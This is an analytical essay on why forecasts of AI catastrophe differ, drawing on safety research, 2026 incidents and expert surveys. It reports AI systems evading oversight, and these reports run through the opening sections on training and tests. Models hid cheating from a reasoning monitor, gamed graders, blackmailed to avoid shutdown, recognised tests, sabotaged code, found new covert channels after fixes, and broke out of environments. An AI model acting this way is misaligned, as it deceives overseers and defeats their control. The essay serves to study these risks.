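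Another result matches Yudkowsky's warning about training an AI against a detector of bad intentions. OpenAI researchers used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and penalised the model when the monitor found signs of cheating. The model kept cheating but learned to hide its reasoning. But Christiano's prediction that researchers would learn from failures and choose better versions of their methods also seems to have come true. METR now credits OpenAI for not training models against their written reasoning.

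Cheating may also show what kind of wrong goals to expect. Yudkowsky's comparison with evolution suggests that training leaves goals too loosely defined. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes the opposite danger, that training could fit the motives of a future, brain-like AI so closely to the reward that the AI exploits every mistake in the reward. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety testing group, found some evidence of such a close fit in the model o3. When what people wanted conflicted with what the grader rewarded, o3 favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on. A goal of getting high scores would be less arbitrary than the goals Yudkowsky expects, but a very powerful AI with that goal might still seize control of the grading.

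### Training a model not to blackmail

Developers have also had some striking successes. In 2025 researchers put AI agents in fictional dilemmas, including some in which they could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses this behaviour as a case study. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on the test, according to Anthropic's summary as quoted by skybrian in *Teaching Claude why*.

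Anthropic got this result partly by training the models on situations other than blackmail. In one set of training conversations, the user, rather than the model, faced a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or escaping oversight. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) reports that other material, unrelated to the test, reduced the bad behaviour by a factor of 3.4. Anthropic then checked whether later training would undo the improvement by taking several versions of a small model, some better aligned than others, and training them further with reinforcement learning. The better-aligned versions stayed ahead on three separate measures.

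This is encouraging because the training worked in situations unlike those it covered. Christiano's breeding analogy suggests that deliberate shaping should work on systems this strong. But Yudkowsky also expected that developers could make weak systems behave, and he predicted failure for much stronger ones.

A perfect score on the test also doesn't show that a model has learned not to blackmail people, because it may have learned only to recognise stories about blackmail. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, which covers an expanded version of the test with scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model's responses often mentioned that it was being tested, so Anthropic wrote that "we do not trust it to be representative" of what the model would do in a real emergency.

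*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later reported four other failures in leading models, in which agents sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers. An optimist could see these as the next problems for developers to fix in the same way, while a pessimist would expect new problems to appear at least as fast as developers remove old ones.

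### Models that recognise tests

Better alignment scores have often come with more signs that models know they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on most measures of alignment, but mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic also found that the more capable Mythos 5 did not always state this awareness. To detect unstated awareness, the company looks for internal activity that indicates it, suppresses that activity, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

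Recognising a test is a step towards the deception that Yudkowsky expects to hide other problems, though a model can recognise a test without planning to deceive. Christiano replied in 2022 that researchers could study deception in advance. He added that the hidden problems would affect the outcome only if researchers solved deception, in which case they could then study those problems. Testers are now studying deception, as he expected, but they have not solved it.

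For now, models are fairly poor at fooling testers. In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to game the evaluation but completely misunderstood what it was measuring in about 70% of samples, according to Forkast. METR (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and who disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also been able to read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.

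METR finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so visible. If OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also notice a model that was systematically seeking power. METR would worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. This position is consistent because it treats visible faults as partly good news. Carlsmith complains that many people worried about alignment count bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. A pessimist could consistently claim to learn nothing from either, but would then have to stop citing bad behaviour as evidence.

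### Carlsmith's four steps

Carlsmith has since argued in detail that alignment is very difficult but that people can work on it piece by piece. In an August 2025 essay about giving AI systems safe motivations, he calls the central problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Like Yudkowsky, he means that developers can't safely test how an AI will behave once it could cause a catastrophe.

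He doesn't think this is hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him if given a good opportunity, although the friend has never had one, and engineers landed on the Moon at the first attempt. AI is harder because people may misjudge its behaviour even in tests, it might be deceiving them, and they can't see clearly how it thinks.

Carlsmith's approach has four steps. First, developers get the AI to follow instructions in situations that are safe to test. Second, they make sure it isn't faking its good behaviour there. Third, they study how its behaviour carries over from one situation to another until they can predict what it will do in dangerous ones. Fourth, they give it instructions that rule out seizing power. He considers the first three steps deep scientific challenges and doesn't call the approach a solution, or even necessarily a plan.

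He is hopeful about the third step because developers can experiment on AI in ways that psychologists can't experiment on people. They can put the same model through a huge number of situations, change one detail at a time, and repeat the tests after each change in training. He imagines a button that would show a summary of a model's behaviour across every situation that is safe to test.

In his later essay on human-like motivations, he argues that an AI's goals don't have to be exactly right. He accepts that a superintelligence that reshaped the world to suit slightly wrong goals would probably destroy nearly everything people value. But he wants an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, not one that people would trust to run the world. He compares such an AI to a program that recognises cats, which may work in an alien way and fail on strange pictures that would never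 fool a person, but can still be reliable on the pictures it sees. An AI might care about something close to honesty instead of honesty itself, which would be dangerous only if the difference mattered in a situation where it could do great harm.

### Ways around a rule

Nobody is searching for pictures that fool the cat program, an advantage that Carlsmith's AI might not have. An AI with an ambitious goal would search for plans to achieve it, and a rule against seizing power would block some of the most effective ones. If developers block one harmful plan, the AI chooses the next most useful plan that their rule doesn't cover, which may be just as harmful. Researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, and Carlsmith calls it perhaps the most central concern in the literature.

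An error rate that would be excellent in a program that recognizes cats could be fatal in an AI that considers many harmful plans. Suppose the AI's aversion to seizing power rejects 99.9% of the harmful plans it considers. If it considers 10,000, about ten will get through, and it may well choose one.

Agents already do something similar on a small scale. When a team at Qwen, a Chinese AI developer, blocked commands that its agents were using to cheat, the agents tried other commands. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, at first to pass messages to each other. OpenAI discovered this in July 2026, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system.

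Carlsmith replies that developers can also limit what an AI can do. If it had only 100 harmful plans available instead of 10,000, there would be about a 90% chance that its aversion would lead it to reject them all. Such limits are more plausible for systems around human level than for a superintelligence, which might find too many plans for anyone to block. His argument therefore works best for AI of moderate ability, which he hopes to use to help align later systems.

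### AI as the alignment researcher

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms". Once people hand all the work to an AI, building that AI was their last piece of alignment research, so they have to get it right themselves. He thinks getting some help from AI is a good idea, but that people should not rely on automated research to keep them safe. He calls doing so a "Hail Mary".

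This is a strong objection to a complete handover. It is weaker against Carlsmith's approach, in which people would use each generation of AI to help them make the next one safe. But if AI research sped up enough, people might have no time to check each step, and the approach would turn into the handover that Conitzer warns about.

In 2022, Christiano predicted that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could probably also greatly accelerate alignment research. Anthropic may be near that point, given the speed-up METR found, but it is less clear that alignment research has sped up as much. In September, Anthropic wrote that preventing reward hacking gets harder as models advance, and called the field "unsettled science". According to Patel, Christiano expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help for only the next few generations of models.

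### From current models to superintelligence

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how far safety training will have to carry over at once. Christiano wrote in 2022 that developers would keep training the AI as it gradually improved, so their methods would never have to carry over to a vastly more capable AI in a single step.

Smaller steps are still risky if there are many of them. If each of ten steps has an independent 95% chance of going well, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. Carlsmith agrees that each higher level of ability is a new test that people may be unable to repeat. But he notes that passing one test is evidence that the methods work, and gives people a more capable AI to help with the next one. Later steps might therefore be safer than the first.

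Anthropic's recent models suggest that progress in alignment won't be steady. Anthropic found that overall misaligned behaviour was slightly worse in Mythos 5.1 than in an Opus model. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, an earlier model, Mythos Preview, was the company's best aligned by every measure it reported, but Anthropic also said it posed the greatest alignment risk of any Claude model. Its failures were rare, but it was capable enough to make them serious. If failures became ten times rarer and each did a hundred times as much damage, the expected harm would be ten times higher.

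Results from current models can narrow the gap between optimists and pessimists, but probably only slowly. Suppose the optimistic view implied a 90% chance that Anthropic could train away blackmail in its tests, and the pessimistic view implied 70%. Success would raise the odds of the optimistic view by a factor of only about 1.3. Raising them by a factor of 19 would take about twelve independent successes, and results from similar models are not independent. A more informative test would be whether safety training developed on one model still worked, unchanged, on a much more capable one, in situations that the more capable model couldn't recognise as tests.

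## How much the expected human response explains

Two people could agree about what such a test would show, and about every other technical question, and still give different estimates of the risk of catastrophe. One might expect developers and governments to slow down, coordinate or learn from early failures, while the other expects them to carry on. Suppose both think the risk is 60% without serious precautions and 15% with them. If the first person thinks there is an 80% chance that people will take the precautions, their overall estimate is 24% (80% × 15% plus 20% × 60%). If the second person thinks the chance is 10%, their estimate is 55.5%. Their odds of catastrophe differ by a factor of about four because they disagree about whether people will take the precautions.

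The size of this effect depends on how much the precautions help. The first row of the table repeats the example, and the other two change the risks.

| Kind of response | Risk without it | Risk with it | Overall, if 10% likely | Overall, if 80% likely | Difference in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions that help a lot | 60% | 15% | 55.5% | 24% | 4 times |
| Precautions that barely help | 95% | 90% | 94.5% | 91% | 1.7 times |
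| A lasting halt | 95% | 5% | 86% | 23% | 21 times |

Yudkowsky's view of ordinary safety work is close to the second row, so he has little reason to change his estimate when companies promise to be more careful. A halt would give him more reason to change it. A factor of 21 would cover the gap between even odds and 95%, but both of those estimates already assume that somebody builds superintelligence, so a halt that stops anyone from building it can't lower them. People can still disagree about how carefully it would be built, but on the numbers in the first two rows, that explains a factor of four at most.

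In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) describes situations ranging from the most political will (Plan A) to almost none (Plan E). In Plan D, a small team inside an AI company gets limited computing power for reducing the risk, and uses it to get research from AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handover to them. In Plan E, hardly anyone is trying to reduce the risk, so the priority is to create the will to act. His estimate of the risk of AI takeover rises from 7% in Plan A to 75% in Plan E, a 40-fold difference in odds.

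Someone who accepted both figures and thought Plan A was 80% likely and Plan E 20% would put the overall risk at about 21%. Someone who thought Plan A was 10% likely and Plan E 90% would put it at 68%. Real forecasts should be less extreme, because the plans in between are also possible. Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D.

Expecting a response can also make someone who takes the danger seriously sound like a sceptic. One OpenAI employee wrote in an online discussion that dangerous superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, but that the odds of its killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were "tiny". This was partly because the employee expected it to take a long time to arrive, and partly because many people would want to prevent a disaster once they saw what such systems were like. The employee stressed that these odds included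 humanity's response.

### Estimates that assume nobody slows down

Other people estimate the risk on the assumption that humans don't respond. In September 2026 Marcus Williams, who works on safety oversight at OpenAI, reportedly put the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The figure is second-hand. Klainerman (2026), a mathematician who thinks fears of extinction are widely exaggerated, credits it to the cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* The news outlet Zeteo lists Williams among the researchers who spoke out after Coxon's resignation.

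Christiano gave 15% for the same three years in the same month, so the two men's odds seem to differ by a factor of 13. But his 15% allowed for a slowdown. His later figure for development at full speed was about even, which differs from 70% by a factor of only 2.3. (He was forecasting a loss of control, a broader event than extinction, so they may disagree by more than this.)

Anyone who uses Williams's 70% to calculate an overall risk has to decide what counts as regulation. He presumably meant rules strong enough to change what the leading companies do. If any regulation counted, the condition had already failed when he spoke, because the European Union's AI Act had given regulators new powers over AI models in August.

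A similar ambiguity caused confusion in the discussion of Christiano's 2023 estimates. One reader gave a 95% or higher chance of disaster if governance was absent or mostly ineffective. Christiano took this to mean that nobody made any policy effort, and said his own figure would be about 50%. The reader then explained that the condition allowed for any amount of effort, as long as it proved insufficient. On that reading only luck could prevent a disaster, so the 95% figure follows partly from the wording and is weaker evidence of how hard alignment is. The reader's uncertainty was about whether people would do enough, and they were reluctant to put a number on that.

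### Whether people would heed a warning

Much of the disagreement about the response concerns what would happen after a "warning shot", an AI disaster or near miss that frightens people without ending civilisation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that some forecasters expect such events to bring protective rules before AI can kill a tenth of the world's population. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that early arguments about AI risk often assumed there would be no meaningful warning. That assumption looks weaker now that AI's abilities have proved uneven and its progress more gradual, but almost nobody is planning how to use a warning.

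Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a mistake to wait for a warning shot. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they list AI systems that had lied, cheated or tried to escape in tests by August 2025, and call humanity's reaction "a collective shrug". They expect any clear disaster to come from a fairly weak AI, since a superintelligence wouldn't leave people a chance to react. People might then learn the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for example, companies could argue that they needed to build a better AI quickly to defend against pandemics.

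Even people who wanted to learn from a failure might not be able to. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable causes, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies can't diagnose a model this way, so they retrain it until the bad behaviour becomes rare. People also disagree about what counts as a warning. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* cites the writer Gwern's observation that "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw from an event, which others may see as a minor bug.

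*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) sets out what would have to be true for an event to change policy. The event would have to come early enough, happen suddenly, surprise people and make a strong impression. People would have to blame AI for it and therefore turn against further development. Someone would also need to have a suitable policy ready.

A pandemic started with AI's help would certainly make an impression, but people might not agree that AI was involved. They still dispute the origin of COVID, and proving that AI had helped someone make a virus could be harder. Governments might also respond by using more AI to prepare for the next outbreak. Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI, but people may get used to them. The public reaction seems to depend more on how much an attack disrupts daily life than on how sophisticated it is. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline caused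 fuel shortages across the southeastern United States and got the White House involved. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours but made little lasting impression outside the security community.

These are good reasons to doubt any particular warning, but a long list of requirements can make success look too unlikely, just as Soares said Carlsmith's list of premises did for catastrophe. If an event had a 70% chance of meeting each of the first six requirements, and they were independent, it would have only a 12% chance of meeting all six. But a sufficiently shocking event would probably meet several together. There might also be many events, and only one has to succeed. With ten independent events at 12% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 71%. If people get used to AI incidents, though, later events would have a lower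 chance than the first.

### What COVID shows

Pessimists often cite the COVID pandemic as evidence of how governments respond to warnings. Biosecurity experts were already worried about gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or contagious. Few researchers do the most dangerous work, so a ban would disrupt fairly little research, and nobody has ruled out a laboratory accident as the cause of the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares note that gain-of-function research was still largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025.

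A comment on *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* draws a more careful conclusion from COVID. The pandemic may be the closest test of whether people worried about a risk can get governments to perform far better than usual. It should make those people rely less on that hope, though it doesn't prove that governments never do anything right.

One reply is that governments can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. They have limited the spread of nuclear weapons, which was probably harder than banning a small field of research would be. This is a fair point, but nuclear weapons cost a lot to maintain, while AI makes money for the companies and countries that develop it.

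Once people were dying of COVID, governments closed schools and borders and paid for vaccines on a huge scale, but they did much less afterwards to prevent another pandemic. The emergency response may encourage someone who expects AI to cause trouble for years before it can take over. But someone who expects the first deadly failure to be irreversible will care only about prevention, where the record is poor.

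### What followed the incidents of 2026

The incidents and public appeals of 2026 were a more direct test. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its work on its most advanced models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Fortune, an appeal for the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development came after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment. Anthropic's chief executive also called for slower development after Coxon's resignation in September.

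The US government did less to slow development. In June it suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes. That limited who could use the models, but not what American companies could build next. In September, Axios quoted the Treasury's reason for rejecting a pause: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If officials in both countries reason like this, their pessimism about each other is partly self-fulfilling.

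Klainerman says OpenAI kept racing. It announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, on the same day Coxon published his warning, and released hundreds of other mathematical results in October. These announcements are weak evidence about the pause, because OpenAI may have built the models behind the results earlier.

People could clearly blame AI for the Hugging Face attack, and the attack led a company to voluntarily interrupt valuable work. Anyone who thought companies would never do this should be somewhat less pessimistic. But the attack didn't quickly lead to a binding American limit on development, so people who expected one serious incident to bring about such a limit should be less hopeful.

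The public was also still paying attention to warnings. Fortune counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at the leading companies since 2023, yet his posts received more than 170 million views within days. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that even a minor disaster could lead to a ban if people in government already wanted one. They compare this to the September 11 attacks, which gave American officials who already wanted to remove Iraq's government an opportunity to invade, even though Iraq had not carried out the attacks.

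None of this shows what governments would do after a disaster that killed many people. Some people who expect warnings to work are imagining something much worse than a hacked company. One commenter imagined an event that killed 10–50% of working-age and politically influential people, leaving the surviving officials afraid for their own lives. People who disagree about whether a warning would work may therefore be picturing events of very different sizes.

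### Harder problems need stronger responses

Coxon wrote that preventing a global race might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", as Fox Business quotes him, and that people did not seem to be on track to do it. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more drastic the action they will think necessary. Because drastic action is usually less likely, people who are pessimistic about the technical problem also tend to be pessimistic about the political response.

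Suppose three people all think there is an 80% chance that companies will adopt stricter testing, a 40% chance that the leading countries will slow development for several years, and a 10% chance of a lasting worldwide halt. They also agree that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the response is strong enough and 90% if it isn't. They disagree only about which response would be strong enough.

| Minimum response needed | Chance of getting it | Overall risk |
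|---|---|---|
| Stricter testing | 80% | 22% |
| Several years' slowdown | 40% | 56% |
| Lasting worldwide halt | 10% | 81.5% |

The three people would give identical forecasts of what governments and companies will do, but their highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 16 in odds. Their disagreement is technical, and it produces such a large gap only because they think stronger responses are less likely. If they all thought a halt was 80% likely and would protect people as effectively as the weaker measures could, all three estimates would be 22% or lower.

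This makes it hard to say how much of the gap between two people's estimates comes from technical beliefs and how much from political ones. The comparison of Carlsmith and Soares attributed one share of their gap to alignment difficulty and another to the later premises about failure and loss of control. But Soares's low opinion of human competence would matter less if he thought alignment required little competence.

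A harder alignment problem can also make a strong response more likely. If models misbehave often and openly, as OpenAI's agents did, governments have more reason to act and more evidence to show voters. This helps only if the difficulty is visible. Yudkowsky expects the most dangerous systems to behave well until they can win. If he is right, the problem could be extremely hard while governments have little reason to think so.

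## What surveys and structured debates have found

The comparisons so far have used a few people who explained their estimates in detail and who may not be typical. Surveys include more people, and some collect more than one estimate from each person, so researchers can test whether people who expect powerful AI sooner also think it more dangerous.

### A survey of researchers in 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI at organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Forty-four replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be worth drastically less than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research. He also asked how likely that outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

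The median answers were 20% for too little research and 30% for misaligned systems. One respondent answered 1.9% and 2%, and another answered 98% and 96%. Their odds for misaligned systems differ by a factor of nearly 1,200, a larger gap than between MacAskill's 3% and Yudkowsky's 95%. A third respondent answered 20% and 90%, explaining that humanity needed a far broader effort than technical research.

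Answers also varied with where people worked. The median estimate of the risk from misaligned systems was 70% at MIRI and 26% among people who named another employer, a more than sixfold difference in odds. Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI. Pessimists may choose to work there, or colleagues may persuade one another, but the survey can't show which.

People in the field also misjudged each other's views. Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from too little research above 10%, but only 11 of the 19 respondents in that group (58%) did. One reader erred in the other direction, predicting a median of 10% when the actual median was 20%. People who adjust their estimates towards their colleagues' opinions, as Hinton does, may therefore be relying on a mistaken idea of what those colleagues think.

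### How wording changes the answers

Another group of researchers ran a survey similar to Bensinger's at about the same time and got much lower answers. Their 75 respondents came from some of the same organisations and gave a median of 10% for existential catastrophe due to AI. Their question also covered deliberate misuse, which should have made the answers higher.

Bensinger's survey had more respondents from MIRI, but this explains only part of the difference. Without them and the people who named no employer, his median for misaligned systems was still 26%. In terms of odds, that is more than three times as high as 10%.

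How respondents gave their answers may explain some of the rest. Bensinger let people write in any probability, while the other survey had a list that began at 0.0001%, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. That list could have made low answers seem normal. Like Carlsmith's reviewers, Bensinger's respondents may have been anchored, since some of them probably knew he thought the risk was high.

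People also interpreted "drastically less" differently. Bensinger thought losing even 10% of humanity's potential would count, while some readers thought the phrase meant losing most of it. One respondent gave 50% for misaligned systems on a broad reading, which included futures that fell short because nobody ever built sufficiently advanced AI, but said the answer would be about 15% on a narrower one. Going from 50% to 15% divides the odds by nearly six, even though the respondent's views about AI stayed the same.

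A question's wording can greatly change the answers of people who haven't thought about the subject before. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median member of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when asked for a percentage. When the question asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. People who take AI risk seriously have firmer opinions, so wording would presumably affect their estimates much less.

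Embarrassment may also affect answers. One person recalled feeling odd about giving 65% in an earlier survey, expecting respected colleagues to say 10%. If many pessimists feel this way, published estimates will be lower than what people in the field believe. Bensinger's anonymous results were higher than most earlier estimates, but other anonymous surveys had produced lower ones, so embarrassment can't be the whole explanation.

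### Timelines and risk in 2026

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%.

The answers ran from 5% to 95%, a 361-fold difference in odds, but the middle half fell between 14% and 50%, a sixfold difference. The most common answers were in the 20s. Nine people gave 70% or more, which pulled the mean above the median.

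Respondents also estimated when there would be an even chance of AGI, defined as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Several said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had left out physical work.

People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the link was weak. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, which means that dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With only 59 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to zero, which would put that share between 23% and zero.

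This supports the earlier conclusion that differences in when proponents expect AGI explain little of their disagreement, though it isn't a complete test. Rough estimates make real correlations harder to detect, and most of the respondents' dates were within a few years of each other. Nearly all the respondents also expected AGI long before 2100, so an earlier date could raise their estimates of the risk only by leaving less time to prepare.

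AGI timelines were more clearly linked to what respondents wanted to fund. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Nearly three quarters of all respondents wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power.

People interpreted "disempowerment" differently, as they had "drastically less" in 2021. One person put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The 25% therefore includes some outcomes that other proponents wouldn't call catastrophes.

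The sample is also far from a cross-section of proponents. The organisers drew most of their guests from a circle that one critic guessed represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. Another critic listed groups with different views, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee replied that about half of the groups on the list were decently represented. The survey may therefore understate how much proponents disagree.

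### Eight weeks of argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would agree if they understood each other better, which surveys can't show. They brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, made forecasts and argued online. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group. The participants tried to summarise each other's views and to find cruxes that events would settle by 2030.

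They were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and a large economy would not count.

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Much of even this small convergence was due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the remaining gap.

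The best crux Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a test. For a typical pair, with estimates of 0.2% and 22.9%, a "yes" would widen the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 30, and a "no" would narrow it to about 19. The pair thought "no" was more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close about 5% of the gap on average. OpenAI's agents did acquire resources in 2026, but that is only one of the three conditions.

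Short-term beliefs may explain more than 5% of the disagreement, because the participants considered each crux separately, and several surprises together might change their minds much more than any one alone. Probability theory also limits how much a sceptic can expect to move. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or above, because that possibility alone would make their present estimate higher than 0.1%.

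Another question, which would probably have increased the disagreement, asked whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Nanda, would halve their estimates by 2030. If they did, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their estimates. The groups trusted different people, so news that reassured one group would mean little to the other. Christiano's estimates have since risen.

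### A broader event and a longer period

The groups agreed much more when the question covered less extreme outcomes.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Difference in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final estimates) | 20% | 0.12% | 208 times |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 times |
| At least one of several severe harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 7 times |
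| At least one of those harms within a thousand years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 times |

The severe harms include extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being, whether caused by misaligned AI, an accident or misuse. Counting all of these harms brings the groups' estimates much closer, even with the same deadline. Extending the deadline then removes most of the remaining difference, because the sceptics expected most of the harm after 2100.

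The two groups disagreed less about whether powerful AI would arrive this century than about what would follow. Both thought AI would probably be better than people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to keep requiring people, and AI's physical abilities to lag behind its mental ones.

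### Disagreement within the concerned group

The study compares people concerned about AI risk with sceptics, so it tells us about disagreements within the concerned group mainly by analogy. The results for the concerned group alone are more direct evidence, but they come from only 11 people. Their estimates still ranged from 2.4% to 55% at the end of the study, a 50-fold difference in odds, and the project had not paired them with each other to discuss their differences.

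They agreed that progress on alignment would be good news. Their median estimate would fall from 25% to 2% if experts they trusted accepted a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030. This fits the evidence from Carlsmith and Soares that the difficulty of alignment matters a great deal to proponents.

Six proponents thought that economic growth of more than 15% in a single year before 2070 would make catastrophe less likely, and five thought it would make it more likely. Some reasoned that such growth would show people could control powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign of more dangerous AI to come. Two proponents who both correctly forecast this growth could therefore disagree more about the risk of catastrophe after it happened.

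Participants' answers also depended on how long they thought about a question. In one case, they estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if, by 2030, AI had killed people in two incidents of increasing size. Their median estimate was 37% when they had about ten minutes, and 17% on a fuller version of the question meant to take about an hour. Their median before considering any incidents was 25%, so the incidents raised the estimate in the quick version and lowered it in the longer one. Small differences in wording or in who replied may explain some of this gap, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on any one conditional estimate.

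Rosenberg and colleagues also trace the gap between the two groups to broader worldviews. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and to distrust long theoretical arguments. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on what participants wrote, and the study did not test it separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open whether the groups would also differ in how much they trust theoretical arguments about other subjects. Christiano and Yudkowsky both accept much of the theoretical case for worry, so they must disagree for some other reason.

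### Whether familiarity makes people more worried

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) suggests that some people are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. He surveyed 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics, and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. Experts in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool that people can always turn off, and thought others exaggerate the danger. Those in the other saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

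These clusters of beliefs don't divide the experts neatly into two camps. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Many of the experts knew little about AI safety. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation. The correlation may also exist because people who were already worried read more about safety.

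Field also gave each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. Only about 10% of the people he invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme, so the sample may not represent either side well.

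A public event at Harvard in March 2026, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), seems to have had more effect. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book, then Kestin put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

The median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This overstates the change, because 54 of the 89 people stayed in the same band and the mean rose only from about 51% to 57%. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none of the 15 lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

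This suggests that hearing the case for the first time can make people more worried, but the evidence is limited. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and people answered just after listening to one of the book's authors. Nobody checked whether the change lasted. The sceptics' views barely changed during the eight-week debate, even though they also learned the arguments.

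At Harvard, people who knew more about the subject did not start with higher or lower estimates than the others. Familiarity is even less likely to explain disagreements among people who take AI risk seriously, most of whom know the standard arguments well.

### Who chooses to answer

Before hearing Soares's talk, the Harvard audience gave a median estimate of about 50%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers, who had not heard the talk either, answered nearly the same question with a median of 5%. The odds implied by these medians differ by a factor of 19.

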